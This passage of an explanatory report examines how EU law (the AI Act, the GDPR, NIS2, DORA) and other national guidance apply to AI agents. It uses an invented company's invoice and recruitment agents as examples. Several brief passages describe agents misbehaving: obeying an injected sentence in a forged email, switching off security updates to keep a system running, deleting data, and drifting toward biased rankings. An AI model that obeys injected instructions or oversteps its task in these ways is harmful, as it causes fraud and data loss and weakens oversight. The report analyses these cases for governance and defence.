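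If they do, the company may have a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful age discrimination could fall under the last category. The company must immediately tell the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the vendor, the company takes on the vendor's reporting duty.

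Under Article 73, the vendor generally has to report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner after a death or a serious disruption of infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. The report goes to the authority that supervises the agent, either a national one or the EU's AI Office. Before informing the authority, the vendor must not change the agent in a way that could hamper the search for the cause. For example, an engineer should not rewrite the instructions that produced the bad rankings before then.

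The amendment did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify recruitment agents as high-risk start in December 2027, so their vendors probably have nothing to report under it before then.

### The standards so far

The Act sets goals, such as effective oversight, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Following these standards is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists one, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers.

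Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the listing of EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. It can help the recruitment agent's vendor show that it has suitable procedures, but not that a particular log is complete or that a recruiter can use the stop function.

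Vendors may instead show buyers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* discusses it alongside the European standard. Nannini and colleagues consider it an unsuitable substitute because it covers risks to the organisation, whereas the European standard covers risks to people outside it. For example, an agent that unfairly rejects applicants harms them but might pose little risk to its vendor. Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 also creates no presumption that a provider complies with the Act.

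The standard on logging, transparency and human oversight matters more for records of agents' actions. If it is published at the end of May 2027 as planned, about six months will remain before the rules apply, and the Official Journal will still have to list it. EN 18286 came out in the summer and was not listed until October. A similar wait would leave vendors perhaps three or four months to adapt their logs, so they will have to start from the drafts.

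Outsiders have had difficulty following this work. In early 2026, confidentiality rules prevented Nannini and colleagues from quoting most of the drafts. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

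### Can an agent that changes untraceably comply?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* claims that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently comply. The argument starts from the provider's pre-launch assessment, which covers only the behaviour the provider foresaw. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of later change, which the recruitment agent can illustrate.

If the agent chooses between search tools that the vendor documented and tested, that is normal operation, because the vendor foresaw it. The vendor may also retrain the model on recruiters' choices, which could require a new assessment if the first one did not cover such retraining. Or the agent may keep notes on which applicants recruiters liked and gradually come to favour people from one university. This case is the hardest, because no engineer has changed anything and the change has no clear date.

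An agent's answers also vary by chance. The vendor cannot tell this variation from a real change unless it has saved the agent's notes, tool list and rules as they stood at different times. Without those records, the vendor cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the vendor therefore fails the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring.

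The paper calls this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk", which is wrong as of December 2026. It was written in April, when the rules were due to apply in August, and elsewhere it more carefully describes the requirements as binding after the applicable dates. For a recruitment agent, that date is now 2 December 2027. A vendor that today sells a recruitment agent whose behaviour drifts does not break the postponed requirements, although it may break other laws.

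The Act's definition of substantial modification also limits the argument. Under Article 3(23), the change must come after the system reaches the market or enters service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the first assessment. It must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. If the agent's notes only make its summaries shorter, the drift is probably not a substantial modification, even if nobody predicted it. Drift towards favouring one university could be a substantial modification, because it may affect accuracy or discriminate against some applicants.

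Article 12 strengthens their case, however, because it requires logs to help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. A vendor whose logs could never reveal such a modification would have trouble meeting that requirement, even if none had occurred.

But a company can detect drift without being able to trace its cause. Suppose the agent ranks the same 200 saved applications several times in February, and any two of its top-20 lists share 17 to 19 names. In May, the new lists share only 12 names with February's. The agent has clearly changed, and the company can suspend it even if nobody knows whether the notes or a new model caused the change. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, not a full explanation of every change. So the argument is convincing for agents whose drift nobody can detect, but less so when regular tests reveal the drift.

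Vendors can also prevent much of the problem by keeping the model version and the list of tools fixed and deleting the agent's notes after each vacancy. If the notes are useful, vendors can instead save dated copies, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and set in advance how large a change requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues recommend measures of this second kind.

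Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the exemption for older systems as lasting until someone substantially modifies the system, but the amended article refers to significant changes in design. An agent that drifts because of its notes arguably still has the same design. A vendor that openly improves its agent in 2028 might therefore lose the exemption, while one that lets its agent drift might keep it. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this, and a court might read the two terms as equivalent, as the Act's original introductory text does. Even then, a system that never had an initial assessment has no agreed baseline for measuring the change.

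Nannini and colleagues trace the difficulty to EU product law. In its general guide to product rules, the Commission interprets that law with firmware updates and similar software changes in mind. The guide's criteria are whether an update has changed the product in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, whether the risk has grown, and whether someone has put the modified product on the market or into service. An agent that changes a little with each vacancy never has a release date that would settle the last criterion.

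### Agents that are not high-risk

Most of the company's 80 known agents are probably like the invoice agent. The AI Act does not require an action log, a human overseer, notice to staff or incident reports for such agents, however much money they handle. Three sets of rules still apply to these agents.

Article 50 applies when agents deal with people or produce certain content. The bans in Article 5 apply to every AI system. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in July 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding. Training the clerks who receive the invoice agent's doubtful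 invoices would count towards this duty.

The company can still choose to apply some of the high-risk duties to other agents. For the invoice agent, keeping logs and having a person who can stop it would be worthwhile, but a formal assessment for regulators would add little. If the company kept records only where the AI Act requires them, it could reconstruct how the recruitment agent ranked 75 applicants, but it would have only the payment system's entry to explain how €4,800 reached a fraudster.

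## Following data protection, security and financial rules

A full log of the invoice agent's work could explain how €4,800 reached a fraudster, but it would also contain a lot of personal information. Most entries name the head of accounts payable. Others show which clerk dealt with a doubtful invoice and how long that took. If the log includes the text the agent read, it might hold an email in which a supplier's bookkeeper, who probably doesn't know that an agent reads the mailbox, apologises that an invoice is late because of an operation.

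The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding and covers information about any identifiable person, whether or not the agent is high-risk under the AI Act. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published advice on applying the GDPR to agents. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats activity logs as a safeguard, because they let an organisation trace what an agent did, but also as a danger, because they can lead to "hyper-surveillance" of the people who use it.

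### The GDPR and the invoice agent's log

The company must decide why it needs the log before it starts collecting data. Investigating wrong payments and attacks is a good reason, and the company can probably rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis. It must show that the log is necessary and that the interests of the people recorded in it do not outweigh the company's. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. If the head of accounts payable later wanted to use the log to compare how fast clerks work, the company would have to justify that new purpose separately and tell the clerks first.

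The log may contain only the personal data this purpose requires. The AEPD points out a risk in components that several agents share. For example, if the invoice agent and the recruitment agent use the same language model service, that service's log could collect suppliers' bank details and applicants' CVs in one place. The authority advises companies to log only the origin and type of each request in shared components, and to keep any content in the log of the application that needs it. The company's evening comparison of payments would still work, because it needs only the request numbers.

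Anyone whose data is in the log can ask for a copy of that data, and the company normally has one month to reply. The company must therefore be able to search the log by person and remove details that would harm someone else's rights. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a customer could learn when and why employees had looked at his data, but normally not which employees. The case did not concern agents, but an agent has no privacy to protect, so a self-employed supplier would have a good argument for learning that agent A-015 had changed their account number.

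An organisation must carry out a formal impact assessment if the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. The AEPD does not think every use of an agent needs one. Under joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an assessment is usually necessary when the processing shows two of nine warning signs, which include systematic monitoring, new technology, and data about people in a weak position, such as employees. A short log of payments might not need an assessment, but storing the full text that all 80 agents read almost certainly would.

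### Limits on monitoring staff

An employer may monitor work systems within limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's private messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

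The invented company should therefore tell its staff what the agents' logs contain, who can read them and why. Investigators should start with the basic entries and open the text of a message only if they cannot answer the question from those entries. A second person could approve each opening, and the log system could record it.

In some countries the company also needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect to represent them. German law gives the council a say over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and labour courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The invoice agent's log would qualify because it shows how quickly each clerk answers. If the company and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Dutch works councils have a similar right of consent. In other countries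 the employer may only have to consult staff.

An agreement with the works council could ban using agent logs to rate individuals, and could let a council member attend when investigators open an employee's messages. The AI Act's duty to inform workers' representatives covers only high-risk systems, so the relevant rules for the invoice agent are the national ones on works councils.

### How long to keep each kind of record

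The GDPR sets no fixed periods. The company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and the AEPD recommends a separate deadline for each category. A schedule for the invoice agent, assuming the company is in Germany, might be:

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and payment records in the accounts | 8 years | German law on accounting documents |
| Action entries for payments and changes to suppliers' details, without message text | 4 years | Most contract claims expire three years after the end of the year in which they arose |
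| Other action entries, such as searches and refused requests | 1 year | An intruder may go unnoticed for months |
| Message text from runs that ended in a payment, a refusal or an error | 3 months | Suppliers usually notice a missing payment within weeks |
| Message text from a sample of other runs | 1 month | Enough time to check the agent's work |
| Individual clerks' response times | 1 month, then only totals for the department | Shows whether approvers have too much work |
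| Copies made for an investigation | Until the case and any claims end | Evidence |

Only the first period comes directly from a statute. The company has to justify the others, and it should change them if, for example, suppliers often complain after four months. The recruitment agent needs its own schedule because of the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems and the time limits for discrimination claims.

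Message text has the shortest retention periods because it reveals the most about people and soon loses much of its value as evidence. An entry showing that A-015 changed an account number reveals little about anyone, but may settle a dispute years later. The schedule also has to cover copies in backups, at the gateway and at the model's developer, because deleting text from the log would achieve little if the developer kept it for years.

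A company can delete messages without breaking a tamper-evident log if each entry holds only a hash of the message. The hash stays in the log after the message is deleted, so the fingerprints of later entries are still correct. But someone could guess a short message, such as an account number, and test the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the program should add a random secret to each message before calculating the hash, and delete the secret together with the message.

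### What data protection authorities have said about agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) concluded in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. It warned that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "help the finance department" would justify access to almost any file, whereas "match suppliers' invoices to orders and pay those that agree" sets a limit. Inside Privacy, a law blog, notes that the report is expressly not guidance. The ICO (2026) promised when it published the report to work with developers and deployers during the year to clarify what the law requires.

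According to Digital Watch's *EDPS warns Shadow AI creates hidden data protection risks*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned in June 2026 that employees who use unapproved AI tools can bypass data protection and security safeguards. The EDPS newsletter adds that such tools can create "regulatory blind spots". For example, a company cannot give a supplier a full copy of their data if some of it is in an agent the company has not found. The EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions, so its advice does not bind companies.

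Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies under the GDPR. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, discusses people who write to someone without knowing that an agent reads the messages. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read. The commission considers this a breach of the GDPR and obtained commitments that it will not happen. The statement concerns those companies' products, but any business that connects an agent to a mailbox should check whether its contract allows the supplier to train models on the contents.

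Authorities have also begun to handle individual cases. AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026) reports a warning in September to a company that was considering an AI tool for screening CVs. A warning carries no fine, but authorities can follow it with binding orders. Tools like the recruitment agent are a particular concern because the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The restriction may therefore still apply when a recruiter simply follows the agent's ranking.

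The AEPD has also received its first notification of a data breach caused by an attacker's AI agent. According to its *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales*, the agent searched for weaknesses and then logged in. Ireland's regulator also expects more cases involving agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).

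The advice that Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) gives individual users would suit companies as well. In October it recommended not giving agents permanent authorisations, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). The agency's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* suggests choosing an assistant that lets users check what it accessed and when, see what it changed, and undo changes they disagree with.

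### Security duties under NIS2 and DORA

Two EU security laws can apply to an agent even if it is not high-risk under the AI Act. Both cover the computer systems an organisation relies on, including any agents, though neither was written for agents.

NIS2 is a directive, so it binds organisations through national law. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as energy, health, food and some manufacturing. The invented company is covered if it makes machinery, but probably not if it runs clothes shops. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial businesses since January 2025, and generally replaces NIS2's corresponding rules for them. DORA would cover the company's bank but not the company itself.

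| Matter | NIS2 | DORA and its technical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Policies on access control and on managing systems and equipment | Only the access each user needs; few shared accounts; regular reviews |
| Logging | Part of preparing for incidents; detailed EU rules for cloud firms and some other digital providers | Decide what to log and for how long; protect logs from tampering |
| Suppliers | Manage security risks from direct suppliers | Keep a register of all contracts for IT services; include required terms |
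| First incident report | Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Within 4 hours of classing an incident as major, and 24 hours of learning of it |
| Next report | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident | Within 72 hours of the first report |
| Final report | Within a month of the 72-hour report | Within a month of the latest interim report |

Both laws also make senior management responsible. Under NIS2, managers must approve and supervise the security measures and take training, and they can be held liable for failures.

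A bank that ran the invoice agent through a clerk's login would have trouble complying with DORA, whose technical rules require users to be identifiable for their actions. The requirement for a unique identity refers to staff, not software, but the bank could not tell the clerk's actions from the agent's if both used the same login.

Under DORA's rules, a bank must review access at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. A-015's extra permission led to a false payment after 15 days, so the required reviews would not have prevented it. Agents also need permissions that expire automatically.

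A bank would have to include its agent subscriptions in its register of supplier contracts. If a subscription supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier. An owner could use the register to find which agents depend on a supplier that has just reported an attack.

The company would probably not have to report the false payments of March 2027 under NIS2, because a loss of €8,850 is not severe for a company with 2,000 staff and there was no serious disruption. The GDPR may still require a report. If A-015 wrongly changed the account number of a self-employed supplier, that number is personal data and the change is a data breach. The company would have to tell the authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put the supplier at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed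 extending this deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk is high.

### The advice of six cyber agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, is advice rather than law. The agencies group the risks of agents into five kinds:

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Example in the invented company |
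|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | A-015 can change the supplier database |
| Design and configuration | The system has an unsafe setup | The list of changed accounts updates only at night |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker misleads it | The invoice agent obeys a sentence in a forged email |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A-015 confirms a false number that A-014 gave it |
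| Accountability | Nobody can trace a result to its cause | The payment record names a clerk who was on holiday |

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible switches off security updates because they require restarts.

The agencies want organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should have no write access to logs, and any request to delete records should wait for a person's approval. An agent's program can still send log entries to a separate logging service, as long as it cannot change them afterwards.

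The agencies also recommend monitoring users' prompts and agents' memory and internal reasoning. A European company that stored all of this indefinitely would probably break the GDPR. It can follow both the recommendation and the law by keeping the text for a short time, restricting who can read it, and keeping basic log entries for longer. The agencies warn that large, repetitive logs make useful information harder to find.

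The guidance's most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but many organisations already use them for riskier or more sensitive ones. Nannini and colleagues list triggering payments, issuing refunds and ranking job applicants among the common uses of agents. The guidance also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. It recommends human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, which suggests that agents sometimes take part in them.

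The advice makes more sense as a starting point. The agencies recommend beginning with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access gradually, because they consider current security practices and standards immature. The deletions at Replit's customer and PocketOS support this caution. But the agencies do not define "low-risk" precisely or compare agents with the people they replace, who also pay false invoices.

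Judging the risk of each action is more practical than judging the risk of a whole job. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the invoice agent, matching an invoice to an order is low-risk, while changing a supplier's bank details is high-risk and an employee should do it. Payments to known accounts fall in between, so the company could hold them until the evening and have a clerk check only the unusual ones.

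### Singapore's framework and Australia's standard

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations in general. Australia's government standard for agentic AI gives federal agencies best-practice guidance, while their binding duties come from other laws and policies.

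| Matter | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | Divide duties among managers, product teams, security staff and users; settle suppliers' duties by contract | Make clear who decides and who is accountable; a separate binding policy requires an owner for each AI use it covers |
| Registers | Give each agent an identity that can be linked to a person or department | The separate policy requires an internal register of AI uses |
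| Logs | Monitor agents in use, with most attention to high-risk actions | Produce reasoning logs that people can audit; set limits on what agents remember and for how long |

Australia has firmer rules than Singapore on ownership and registers, but a register of uses can leave out individual agents. An agency might enter "invoice processing" once, even though two agents do the work. A reviewer would then not see agent A-015 or the access that let it change suppliers' details. Singapore's approach of identifying each agent avoids this problem only if the organisation also keeps a complete list of its agents.

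A model's written reasoning can be incomplete, so an Australian agency should also keep the model's tool calls and their results. Singapore puts more emphasis on human supervisors, including training them not to trust an agent just because it has been reliable before.

Both governments expect organisations to let agents carry out some steps without approval, as long as people can intervene. The Australian standard describes high-volume public services as a promising use for agents. Many of these services handle sensitive personal data, so an agency could follow the standard and still use agents for more than the low-risk, non-sensitive tasks that Australia's cyber agency recommends.
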